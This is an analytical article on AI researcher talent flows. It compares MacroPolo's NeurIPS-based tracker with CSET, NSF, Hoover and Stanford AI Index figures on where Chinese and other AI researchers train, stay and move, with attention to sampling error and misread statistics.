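# How MacroPolo's AI talent findings compare with those of CSET, the Stanford AI Index and other studies

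## What did MacroPolo measure, and what did it find?

MacroPolo was a think tank inside the Paulson Institute, a Chicago organisation that former US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson founded in 2011 to work on US-China relations. From 2019 its staff estimated where the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers had studied and where they went on to work. Damien Ma, its managing director, said in the Odd Lots podcast episode *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts* that they did this because an AI industry needs computing power, training data and skilled people, and nobody had looked much at the people. MacroPolo published the Global AI Talent Tracker in 2020, with an update for 2022, and its figures became standard in arguments about American and Chinese strength in AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Stanford's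 AI Index and elsewhere have counted different groups in different ways, and some of their results appear to contradict MacroPolo's.

MacroPolo counted authors at one large annual machine-learning conference, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). In 2019, NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers, 21.6% of submissions, according to Synced's *NeurIPS 2019* (2019). MacroPolo treated anyone with an accepted paper as a "top-tier researcher", roughly the top 20% of AI research talent.

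### The first counts, from NeurIPS 2018

MacroPolo began with a much narrower sample. In April 2019 its analyst Joy Dantong Ma looked up all 113 people who wrote the 30 papers chosen for oral presentation at NeurIPS 2018, out of more than 4,800 submissions. *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open* (2019) reported that 68 of them (60%) worked at American institutions, but only 29% of all 113 had earned their undergraduate degree in the United States. Ten came from China, of whom nine were already in the United States and the tenth was about to arrive for graduate school.

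A month later, a colleague widened the count to all 3,824 authors at the conference, and China looked much stronger. About a quarter of the authors were Chinese-born, compared with 9% of those with oral presentations, and a third of this larger Chinese-born group worked at Chinese institutions. The evidence was thin. According to the notes to MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), the analyst listed 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames and researched a random sample of 69. The finding that 78% of Chinese-born authors with American graduate training were at US institutions came from 14 people, 11 of whom had stayed, and has a stated margin of error of 22 percentage points either way.

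A third article, MacroPolo's *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019), covered 15,616 authors from ten years of NeurIPS. It estimated that about 2,800 of them had done their undergraduate studies in China, and that roughly three-quarters of that group were working outside China by 2019, mostly in the United States.

### How the tracker works

The 2020 tracker dropped the surname search and sampled authors of every background. Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* (2020), the launch announcement, names Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee as its authors. They started from the accepted papers of NeurIPS 2019 and drew a sample of 675 researchers, a size that appears in Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a later follow-up of some of the same people. Accounts of the draw differ.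 A newsletter item, *Mapping AI’s Talent Pipeline*, has MacroPolo picking authors at random, while a blog post, *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), has it picking papers at random and then taking their authors. (This sounds like a quibble, but it affects the margin of error.)

Sheehan and Banerjee then looked up each person's undergraduate university, graduate school and current employer. They defined a researcher's "origin" as the country of the undergraduate degree, so a "China-origin" researcher is someone with a first degree from a Chinese university, regardless of nationality. They counted current graduate students as working where they study.

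Companies have laboratories abroad, so MacroPolo needed rules for assigning workplaces to countries. It used the institution's headquarters when describing who works at US institutions, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counts toward the US total, but it used physical location when describing where China-origin researchers are now. The headquarters rule matters a lot in Europe, where, according to MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, most top-tier researchers outside universities work for American companies, for instance at Google's laboratory in Zurich.

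MacroPolo ranked institutions by a fractional count of authors. In the usual form of fractional counting, a paper with four authors gives each author's institution a quarter of a credit, so a university cannot climb the ranking by adding names. For 2019, Google, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Microsoft Research took the top five places, and only two Chinese institutions, Tsinghua and Peking University, made the top 25, as China Banking News reported. By 2022, Huawei and three more Chinese universities had joined those two in the top 25.

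MacroPolo also identified a "most elite" group, which it calls the top 2%. Ma said on Odd Lots that this group consists of researchers who wrote papers that the conference accepted for oral presentation.

For the update, MacroPolo repeated the exercise with the December 2022 NeurIPS conference. The sample size is unclear because no number appears in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the regional breakdowns, or the Paulson Institute's press release, *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World’s Best and Brightest AI* (2024).

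### The results for 2019 and 2022

The figures below cover top-tier researchers. The workplace figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang. The figures on the make-up of the American workforce come from *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, a syndicated New York Times story on WRAL TechWire.

| Top-tier researchers (authors of accepted NeurIPS papers) | 2019 | 2022 |
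|---|---|---|
| China-origin | 29% | 47% |
| US-origin | 20% | about 18% |
| At US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| At Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Working outside their country of origin | 55% | 42% |
| China-origin, as a share of those at US institutions | 27% | 38% |
| US-origin, as a share of those at US institutions | 31% | 37% |

The 55% for the share working abroad is calculated from MacroPolo's update, which describes 42% as a drop of 13 points. *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the MacroPolo article that accompanied the first tracker, put the share at 53%. MacroPolo presumably revised the older figure.

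In 2019, 56% of China-origin researchers were in the United States and 34% in China. Of those who had finished graduate school in America, 88% had stayed to work there. The American lead therefore depended heavily on Chinese graduates. Sheehan calculated that if every China-origin researcher in the United States had to go home, America would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers and the number in China would more than double.

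Those losses would have lowered the United States' 2019 share from 59% to about 42% and raised China's from 11% to about 28%. MacroPolo found those same shares in 2022, although no exodus had taken place. China-origin researchers made up a larger part of the American workforce that year than before.

The table allows a rough estimate of what happened instead. In 2019, 59% of authors worked at US institutions and 27% of those were of Chinese origin, so China-origin researchers at US institutions made up about 16% of all authors. The 2022 figures, 42% and 38%, also give 16%. Over the same period, the China-origin share of all authors grew from 29% to 47%, so nearly all of the increase came from researchers working outside the United States, most of them surely in China. On this arithmetic, only about a third of China-origin authors were at US institutions in 2022, down from more than half in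 2019. The estimate is useful because, as Sheehan and Zhuang point out, the 2022 study gives no direct figure for how many stayed in China, but it multiplies rounded percentages from a sample and could easily be off by several points.

The fall in the American share came mostly from researchers at US institutions who were from neither China nor the United States. They made up about 25% of all authors in 2019 and about 10% in 2022. Some of this decline reflects more Indian researchers staying in India, which nearly none did in 2019 and a fifth did in 2022.

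These figures are all shares of a growing total. MacroPolo reports 2,671 accepted papers for 2022, up from 1,428 in 2019. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, US institutions had about a third more top-tier researchers in 2022 than in 2019, even though their share fell by 17 percentage points.

The most elite group looks more American than the top tier as a whole. According to China Banking News, 65% of this group worked in the United States in 2019, and by origin 35% were American, 12% Indian and 10% Chinese. For 2022, MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024) gives origins of 28% American and 26% Chinese. MacroPolo still described the United States as "far and away the leading destination" for this group. The MIT Technology Review article also uses "elite" when it reports that the share working in America fell from three-fifths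 to two-fifths, but that result is for the whole top tier.

The rise from 10% to 26% is the least reliable of MacroPolo's comparisons, because the elite group covered a larger share of submissions in 2022 than in 2019. NeurIPS 2019 had only 36 oral presentations from 6,743 submissions, or about 0.5%, and MacroPolo labelled the elite "top 0.5%" in its first tracker. For 2022, NeurIPS's *2022 Fact Sheet* (2022) lists 184 main orals from 9,634 submissions, or about 1.9%. In 2018 and 2019, China-origin researchers made up a much smaller share of oral presenters than of all authors, so a broader elite group would probably have raised their share even with no other change. How much of the rise this explains is unknown. A fairer baseline for 2019 would have included the 164 papers given five-minute "spotlight" talks, which would have made the group about 3% of submissions.

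### How far to trust the method

The label "top 20%" is wrong if taken literally, because an acceptance rate describes papers, not people. In 2019, 15,920 people submitted papers, according to the programme chairs of NeurIPS (2019), and roughly 5,000 of them, or about 31%, had a paper accepted. This differs from the acceptance rate for papers because papers can have several authors and authors can submit several papers. The people who submit to NeurIPS are also not a representative sample of AI researchers, and their chances of acceptance varied. Papers whose authors were all outside the pool that NeurIPS invites to review were accepted about 10% of the time, while the most senior reviewers had about 35% of their own submissions accepted. The gap probably reflects both better papers and better connections.

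Even the acceptance rate for 2022 is uncertain. MacroPolo gives 25.6%. The conference's fact sheet lists 20%, but the paper counts next to it work out to 30%. "Authors of accepted NeurIPS papers" describes the group well without assigning it a percentile.

Using the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as their country of origin is a sensible shortcut with predictable errors. It classifies someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in California as American, and an American who went to college in Edinburgh and then returned home as a foreigner working in the United States. In its 2018 analysis, MacroPolo used the location of a researcher's high school when it could find it, and warned that its method might slightly undercount Chinese researchers.

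That same analysis excluded some authors with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions because their undergraduate education was unknown, and the tracker may also have had missing records. Its percentages imply that the 2019 sample included about 110 China-origin researchers in the United States, but Sheehan and Zhuang count exactly 100 at US institutions. The numbers would fit if MacroPolo had found degrees for only about 615 of the 675 people in the sample, though this is a guess from the arithmetic.

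MacroPolo's figures are also subject to sampling error. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* has some trait, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.29 and *n* = 675, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the China-origin share in 2019 was plausibly anywhere from 26% to 32%. If MacroPolo sampled whole papers, the true margin is wider, because co-authors often come from the same laboratory and country, and each additional co-author therefore adds less information than a person sampled independently. Statisticians account for this with a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of authors per paper and *ρ* measures how alike they are. With four authors per paper and a *ρ* of 0.5, both chosen for illustration, the design effect is 2.5. The 675 people then give about the same precision as 270 people sampled independently,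 and the margin grows to 5.4 points.

The largest changes are bigger than the likely sampling error. If the 2022 sample was about as large and as clustered as the 2019 sample, the margin of error on the difference between the two years is around 8 percentage points, and the China-origin share rose by 18. The changes in where researchers work are nearly as large. Estimates for smaller countries are less certain. MacroPolo warns that its sample for the Middle East held fewer than 35 people, which gives a share near one half a margin of error of about 17 points, before accounting for clustering. The same caution applies to its statement that Japan lost 85% of its top-tier talent after 2019.

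A larger sample of NeurIPS papers would not fix the limits of relying on one conference. *Global AI Talent Flows* objected that conference papers miss much of the best work at Chinese technology companies, especially in building systems at scale, and doubted that most of China's top talent was at Tsinghua and Peking University. The objection also applies to American companies when they don't publish their research. Ma accepted the general point and said MacroPolo did not claim its sample was comprehensive. Relying on one conference also makes changes between years harder to interpret. China's share of NeurIPS authors can rise because more Chinese researchers reach the conference's standard or because more of those who had already reached it decide to submit there, and authorship at NeurIPS alone cannot distinguish between the two.

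### The closure, and new figures at the old address

MacroPolo shut down after eight years, without a third round of the tracker. In early January 2026, a notice on its archived website still stated that "no new work will be published henceforth on this site". The Economist extended the series in 2025, and Sheehan, by then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, returned to part of the 2019 sample.

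Later in 2026, the same web address hosted new work. Its front page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, says that China trained 47% of the world's top AI researchers and that 72% of those researchers now work in the United States. MacroPolo put that second share at 56% for 2019, and the arithmetic above suggests it was nearer a third in 2022. The page describes an "independent research platform" but names no owner, editor or staff, and it is not known who runs it.

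There are good reasons not to use the site's numbers. Its tracker page, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labeled version 3.0, gives China's share as 38%, but the front page gives 47%. The tracker page reports 4,622 researchers from three conferences that it lists as accepting 9,087 papers in total. That is about one researcher for every two papers, whereas NeurIPS 2018 had nearly four authors per paper. Another page, *AI Research Talent Data*, attributes the same 4,622 people to NeurIPS 2024 alone. The tracker page also reports that China kept 16% of its top researchers in 2019, whereas MacroPolo found 34%.

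The site defines the 72% in two different ways. *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing — And Then Leaving* (2024) at one point gives it as the share of those who leave China, while other pages give it as the share of everyone educated there. The article has nearly the same title as MacroPolo's July 2019 piece and a footer crediting MacroPolo and the Paulson Institute, but its text and figures are new. The site's *Methodology* page is a few short paragraphs and gives no sample size.

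*Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (Myers, 2026), a policy sheet from July 2026, already cites the 72% figure, attributing it to "one AI research tracker" without naming the tracker. The new tracker page is almost certainly the source, directly or through an intermediate source, because the sheet also includes a sentence about US institutions employing 59% of elite researchers that matches the page word for word.

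## Do foreign researchers trained in the United States stay there?

MacroPolo found that 88% of China-origin authors who had finished graduate school in America were still working there in 2019. That figure covers only people who were publishing at NeurIPS, whereas a stay rate usually measures the share of all graduates who are still in the country some years later. CSET's researchers have estimated this broader rate from several sources, and their results mostly agree with MacroPolo's. Most foreigners who earn an American PhD in AI or a related field stay in the country, and Chinese graduates are more likely to stay than Europeans.

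### AI PhD graduates

CSET's *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019) collected the career histories of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates from American universities. About 90% of the foreign graduates took a job in the United States after graduating, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. The five-year rate was 91% for Chinese graduates and around 75% for Europeans. Of those who left, most went to American allies and partners such as Britain, Canada and South Korea, and less than 20% went to China. This implies that less than 4% of all the foreign graduates ended up in China.

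Many people in Washington believed otherwise at the time. A 2018 report from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit stated that "nearly all" Chinese graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) left the country after their degrees. Others cited China's Ministry of Education, which counted eight students coming home in 2018 for every ten who went abroad. Remco Zwetsloot, who led the CSET study, answered both in Good Authority's *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?* The Pentagon report was wrong. The ministry's figure could be right without contradicting CSET's, because it covers students at every level in every country. PhDs make up only 5% of the foreigners who graduate from American universities in AI, and master's students 79%. Nobody has good data on how many master's students stay.

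The five-year figures also rest on fewer people than the full sample of 2,000, which includes Americans. According to Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020), CSET's career data covered the classes of 2014 to 2018, so only the earliest graduates could have been out for five years by 2019. Still, about 90% of the 2018 class took jobs in the United States straight after graduating, much the same as in 2014.

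Aiken and colleagues also surveyed AI PhDs from 20 top-ranked American programmes between November 2019 and January 2020. They wrote to 2,325 people and 254 replied, a response rate of 11%. Of the respondents, 83% worked in the United States, but this figure includes US citizens, who made up 58% of respondents. Among the non-citizens, 76 of 109, or about 70%, worked in the United States.

That 70% deserves little weight because few people replied and academics were over-represented. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people who go to China are harder to trace from America. Among graduates whose email addresses CSET could not find, 17% worked in China, compared with 1% of those whose addresses it could find. The same problem can affect any study that relies on online profiles or email.

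CSET's later work misstates another of the survey's figures. It cites the survey for the claim that 74% of foreign-born graduates of top AI programmes planned to seek permanent residency or citizenship, but 74% is the share among 50 temporary residents who already had jobs in the United States. The survey is more useful for understanding why people leave. Of the 43 respondents working abroad, about half gave family reasons for leaving, about a third named research opportunities elsewhere, and 23% mentioned immigration problems. Easier visas would have kept some of them, but probably not most.

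### What the government surveys add

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, runs two surveys covering far more people. In one, it asks every new PhD graduate where they intend to live in the coming year, and in the other, it tracks where a large sample of past graduates actually live. Neither survey has a separate category for AI, so computer science is the closest available field.

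*Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020) analyses the stated intentions of people who graduated between 2000 and 2017. In computer science, 87% of foreign graduates in 2017 planned to stay. Among Chinese computer scientists, nearly 95% planned to stay in 2016–17, though preliminary data for 2018, from about half the eventual respondents, showed a four-point drop to 90%. Intentions can change, but most respondents answer the survey in their last semester or soon after graduating, when they usually know where they are going next.

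Newer figures suggest that Chinese graduates have become slightly less inclined to stay. The NSF's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) reports graduates' intentions in *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas* (2026). The share of Chinese science and engineering PhD graduates planning to stay fell from 82.7% in 2012–15 to 78.7% in 2020–23, while the share for all foreign graduates rose from 73.4% to 76.3%. These percentages are lower than CSET's partly because NCSES includes people who skipped the question in the total. The number of Chinese graduates planning to stay still grew, from about 14,900 to about 18,400, because many more were finishing PhDs.

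*The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) uses the NSF's 2017 survey to measure actual residence. Of the roughly 178,000 foreigners who earned STEM PhDs from American universities between 2000 and 2015, 77% were living in the United States in February 2017. This figure combines people who had graduated 16 years earlier with people who had graduated less than two years earlier, so it isn't a stay rate after any fixed period.

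Corrigan and colleagues first tried the 2019 survey, but they published figures from the 2017 survey after the NSF warned that graduates living abroad had been less likely to respond in 2019. This could bias the 2019 estimates for single countries such as China. The overall stay rate was roughly 77% in both years.

The first row of the table shows their results, and the rows below it show two later rounds of official estimates. The middle rows come from the previous edition of the NCSES table. The last two rows come from the most recent edition, *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), and describe where people lived in February 2023.

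| Year of PhD | Time since graduating | All foreign graduates still in the US | Chinese | Computer science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2015 | mixed | 77% | 90% | 76% |
| 2010–12 | about 10 years | 65% | 81% | 63% |
| 2015–17 | about 5 years | 71% | 88% | 79% |
| 2012–14 | about 10 years | 68% | 85% | 76% |
| 2017–19 | about 5 years | 73% | 83% | 75% |

The five-year stay rate for Chinese graduates fell from 88% to 83% between the two editions, while the rate for all foreign graduates rose slightly. The five-point drop is weak evidence of a change in behaviour, because these rates can also move for other reasons. The ten-year rate in computer science and mathematics jumped from 63% to 76%, even though the 2012 graduates appear in both groups. Behaviour is unlikely to have changed that fast, and sampling noise and a change in how NCSES classifies fields probably explain much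 of the jump. The Chinese ten-year rate also rose. A modest recent decline among Chinese graduates is plausible, since the share who said they intended to stay also fell, but there was no mass departure by early 2023.

### Established researchers

Corrigan and colleagues found that Chinese and Indian graduates who leave the United States mostly do so immediately after finishing their degrees, while graduates from other countries leave gradually over the years. If that pattern holds in AI, Chinese researchers who have already settled in American jobs should be especially likely to stay. Two studies followed roughly similar researchers.

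In *Voices of Innovation* (2023), Sara Abdulla and Husanjot Chahal of CSET listed the 100 most-published AI researchers with American affiliations between 2010 and 2021, the 100 most cited, and the 100 with the highest h-index. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) The lists overlap and contain 217 people in total. At least 152 were born or educated abroad, including 50 with origins in China. In September 2022, 87% of the foreign group still had an American affiliation, though some also held a post in another country. Between 73% and 85%, depending on the list, worked only for American institutions.

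Abdulla and Chahal's selection method favours researchers who stayed. They counted only papers written with an American affiliation, so even an excellent researcher who left after three years would rarely have had enough papers to qualify. Most of the group were also over 45 and had probably arrived before 2010, so their careers are weak evidence of what a new graduate would do now.

Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where the 100 China-origin researchers at US institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample worked in late 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked at companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or working as postdocs. The 13% who left over six years amount to a little over 2% a year, during a period that included the pandemic, visa restrictions and a series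 of prosecutions of Chinese scientists.

With only 100 people, the 95% confidence interval around the 87% retention rate is roughly 79% to 92%, and somewhat wider if MacroPolo's sample included co-authors who tend to make similar moves. The result is therefore consistent with a small fall in retention or no change, but it rules out a large exodus from this group. If Sheehan and Zhuang kept MacroPolo's headquarters rule, someone who had moved to an American company's laboratory in China would count as having stayed.

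The follow-up also doesn't cover people who came later, because everyone in it was already at an American institution in 2019. A student who arrived in 2022 faced different visa rules and had much better prospects in China's AI industry, and might make a different decision about staying.

A stay rate also counts everyone equally, but some of the ten who went to China have been very influential. Yang Zhilin, who earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models that many American start-ups now build on. Another returnee founded a company, two took leadership roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

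More recent reports focus on people of this stature. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reported in September that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists had left American posts for China so far that year. Academics interviewed for the article attributed the departures to uncertain research funding and suspicion of Chinese researchers in the United States, and to larger budgets in China. The article cites a Stanford study in which the number of scientists returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022.

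The Stanford count covers every field and returns from every country, but it doesn't include the number who stayed abroad. Returns would have risen even if the share returning had not changed, because more Chinese scientists were working abroad. Many people can return even when the stay rate is high. NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) reports that about 2,700 of the 15,800 Chinese who earned American PhDs in 2017–19 were outside the United States in 2023. That is about 900 people from each year's class, although 83% of the graduates were still in the country.

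The dozen departures in 2026 are harder to dismiss, because nobody has yet measured that year's stay rate. The latest official residence figures are from February 2023, and Sheehan and Zhuang's article appeared in December 2025. If senior researchers started leaving at two or three times the old rate in 2026, the available statistics would not show it. So far, the reports establish that some important people have left, but not that most are leaving, and the clearest recent case in the article is a semiconductor specialist. The reports are a reason to repeat the Carnegie follow-up with a larger sample.

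### Why DeepSeek's authors mostly went home

A study of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek seems to contradict the findings above. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 people whose affiliations they could establish, 49 had at some point been affiliated with an American institution, and most of those 49 were back in China. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering seven papers and 356 authors. Eighty had a past American affiliation, and most of them were also in China. Of everyone who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

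The Hoover study concludes that America has a retention problem, but its data can't support this because it selected people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese researchers train in America, 900 stay and 100 go home. A company in China then recruits 20 of those who went home, and two who stayed contribute to its papers from abroad. A study of the company's 22 American-trained authors will find that 91% returned to China, although 90% of all the researchers stayed in America. These numbers are invented, but the real situation is similar. A study of researchers at Google's California offices would have the opposite bias and find that almost everyone stayed.

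"American-trained" also overstates how much training many of these people had in the United States. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 had an American affiliation for just one year, which might mean a visit or an exchange. Even in the larger 2026 group, only 13 had spent five or more years in the United States. A PhD takes about five years, and the people CSET studied had completed one.

Some of the American links may also be cases of mistaken identity. Zegart and Johnston took affiliations from OpenAlex, a catalogue that matches papers to authors automatically, and common Chinese names are easy to confuse when written in Latin letters. They list Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the current employers of DeepSeek authors in America, but both are unlikely employers for people who build language models.

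Hoover's data are much better evidence about where a leading Chinese laboratory finds its staff than about whether foreign researchers stay in the United States. In the 2026 update, 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, so American policies to retain foreign researchers did not apply to them.

### Staying and arriving

The number of foreign researchers in the United States depends on what share of them stay and how many new ones arrive, and even a high stay rate measures only the first. At the rate of loss in the Carnegie follow-up, a group with no new arrivals would take about 30 years to shrink by half, ignoring retirements. But AI research has been growing so fast that the same group's share of the field would shrink within a few years.

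Even CSET's optimistic 2019 study reported early signs of trouble with arrivals. The number of American universities that said they had lost foreign applicants to other countries, including the applicants' own, tripled between 2016 and 2018. Sheehan and Zhuang found high retention but worried that fewer of China's best researchers were coming to the United States. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that this decline in arrivals might eventually matter more than the departures.

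PhD statistics take years to reflect a change in how many foreign students come to the United States. The number of computer science PhDs going to foreigners on temporary visas rose from 3,983 in 2012–15 to 6,046 in 2020–23. But a PhD takes about five years, so most of the later group had applied before the pandemic, and many before the visa restrictions that began in 2018. Students who decided in 2021 not to come would be missing from the graduating classes of about 2026 and after.

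## Are fewer AI researchers moving to the United States?

Fewer AI researchers are probably moving to the United States, but the figures quoted most often as evidence don't directly measure how many are arriving. Some show where researchers work at one moment, and the most dramatic one is the difference between arrivals and departures.

The Economist extended MacroPolo's series to NeurIPS 2025. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, half of the researchers presenting there had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, and nearly 70% of those with Chinese undergraduate degrees now work in China. MacroPolo found that 34% of China-origin researchers worked in China in 2019. In its 2022 results, Chinese institutions employed 28% of all authors, and 47% of authors were of Chinese origin. If nearly everyone at a Chinese institution had a Chinese degree, about 60% of China-origin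 researchers worked in China that year.

On these figures, most of the shift took place between 2019 and 2022. The later rise in the China-origin share, from 47% to about 50%, could easily be sampling error. Even a simple random sample as large as MacroPolo's first one would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points around a share of 50%.

The ranking of institutions has changed as well. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites data that ranked Tsinghua University first and Google second by authors' affiliations at NeurIPS 2025, followed by Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The top five institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 ranking were all American, though the two rankings may count authors differently.

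A larger share of Chinese researchers working in China doesn't necessarily mean that fewer are moving to the United States. More could be returning, or more of those who would have stayed in China anyway could be publishing at NeurIPS. Returning researchers probably don't explain much of the increase, because the Carnegie Endowment follow-up found that 87 of 100 China-origin researchers were still at US institutions after six years.

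### A smaller share of a much larger conference

A group's share of NeurIPS authors can fall while the group grows. China-origin researchers at US institutions are probably an example. According to MacroPolo's figures, they made up about 16% of all authors in both 2019 and 2022.

The 2025 share can be estimated by taking the China-origin authors who work outside China and subtracting those in countries other than the United States. If half of all authors are of Chinese origin and about 30% of those work outside China, then China-origin authors abroad make up about 15% of all authors. In 2019, countries other than China and the United States had 10% of all China-origin authors, or about 15% of those outside China. If the first percentage was the same in 2025, China-origin authors in the United States made up about 10% of all authors. If the second was the same, they made up about 13%.

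KrASIA reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, about twice as many papers as it accepted in 2022.

| China-origin researchers at US institutions | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all NeurIPS authors | 16% | 16% | 10–13% |
| Accepted papers at the conference | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,290 |
| Size of the group, if 2019 = 100 | 100 | about 187 | about 230–300 |

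On this estimate, the group was between 25% and 60% larger in 2025 than in 2022. The number of people in it would have fallen only if its share had dropped below about 8%.

The calculation assumes that the number of authors grew as fast as the number of papers. If researchers now co-write more papers each, the number of people grew more slowly. The calculation also assumes that The Economist's sample is comparable with MacroPolo's. It mixes two ways of assigning people to countries, since MacroPolo's workplace shares use the location of an employer's headquarters and the 2025 estimate starts from where people work. In 2019 both methods gave the same result for this group. MacroPolo found 56% of China-origin authors physically in the United States, and 56% of 29% is 16%, the same share as by headquarters.

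These figures don't measure arrivals. Someone who came to the United States as a student in 2018 and first published at NeurIPS in 2025 joins the count in 2025, seven years after moving. The number of Chinese researchers at US institutions could therefore keep growing for years after arrivals began to fall.

### Where the 89% figure comes from

The AI Index is an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the latest edition, claims that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the most recent year.

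The chapter's text and chart describe net flow (arrivals minus departures), which fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The mobility section gives no separate figures for arrivals, and the web version of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) puts the claim directly above the chart of net flows. So the 89% is almost certainly a fall in net flow, and the highlight wrongly describes it as a fall in the number of people moving to America.

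Net flow can fall much more than arrivals do. Suppose 500 researchers arrive in a country in one year and 300 leave, for a net flow of 200. Some years later, 450 arrive and 420 leave, for a net flow of 30. Net flow has fallen 85%, but arrivals have fallen only 10%. Net flow would also fall to 30 if 330 researchers arrived and 300 left, a drop in arrivals of about a third, or if arrivals rose to 600 and departures to 570.

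Net flow is arrivals minus departures, so both net flow and arrivals could have fallen 89% only if departures had also fallen 89%. Such a large drop in departures would be odd if the country were losing its appeal.

A drop of 89% since 2017 and 80% since 2024 implies net flows of roughly 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024. Net flow therefore rose by more than a third between 2017 and its 2022 peak before it collapsed, although "since 2017" suggests an eight-year decline.

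### What the mobility data cover

The appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the figures as 12-month moving averages but doesn't give a unit. The unit is probably people per month, because every value labeled on the chart for 2025 is a whole number of twelfths (India's −16.92 is −203 divided by 12), as an average of twelve monthly headcounts would be. If so, the American figure of 26.0 is equivalent to 312 people a year, and the peak was about 3,900 a year. The same dataset has about 220,000 people in the United States, so even at its peak, net migration added less than 2% a year to a pool of that size.

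The data cover 21 countries and come from Zeki, a company that has identified 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models. The lack of data on China is a serious gap in a measure of migration to America, because China supplied more of the foreign researchers in MacroPolo's American sample than any other country.

Zeki's data may also miss Chinese researchers who leave China. A move between two covered countries adds one person to the destination's net flow and subtracts one from the origin's, so the 21 net flows would add up to zero if the data contained only such moves. The 2025 labels add up to a net gain of only about four people for the year. If Zeki were counting many arrivals from China, or from Iran or Russia, which it also doesn't cover, the total should be well above zero unless a similar number of people were leaving for those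 places. A Tsinghua graduate who starts a PhD at Stanford, for example, probably isn't counted as an arrival.

India seems to account for most of the American decline. Most of the national charts run from −40 to 40, but India's runs down to −350. Its net outflow had shrunk to about 17 a month by 2025. No other country in the data had an outflow large enough to match the American peak. The decline that the AI Index reports as a general loss of appeal may be mainly a fall in the number of Indian researchers whom Zeki observed moving to the United States.

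Some of the fall may not be real. Zeki relies on people's career histories, and when a history is out of date, it assumes that the person still lives where they last reported living. A researcher who moved from Bangalore to Seattle in mid-2025 and hasn't updated their profile still counts as living in India. Late updates also hide departures from the United States, so they push net flow towards zero whether it is positive or negative. They matter most in the final year of the series, which is when the 80% drop occurs. Averaging over 12 months smooths the line but can't add moves that nobody has reported. One way to test this is to see whether the 2025 figure rises in the next edition.

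If the net figures are right, the loss rate in the Carnegie follow-up, a little over 2% a year, allows a very rough estimate of how much arrivals have fallen. If 2% of the 220,000 people in Zeki's American pool left each year, there would be about 4,400 departures a year, and arrivals would have fallen from about 8,300 a year at the peak to 4,700, or 43%. If departures had instead doubled to 4,400 over the same period, arrivals would have fallen by 23%. Both declines would be large, but well short of 89%. Zeki tracks movement in both directions, so the AI Index could settle the question by publishing arrivals and departures separately.

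### LinkedIn's migration rate

The AI Index has a second measure of migration in a different chapter, Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026). LinkedIn counts members who change the location on their profiles, subtracts departures from arrivals, and divides the result by the country's total membership:

net AI talent migration = (arrivals − departures) ÷ LinkedIn members × 10,000

By this measure the United States gained 1.2 AI workers per 10,000 members in 2025. Luxembourg had the highest rate among the tracked countries at 5.23, and Britain had 1.04. The exact American number is uncertain because another chart in the chapter labels the 2025 value 0.92 and the appendix uses 1.07 in an example, but all three American figures are positive.

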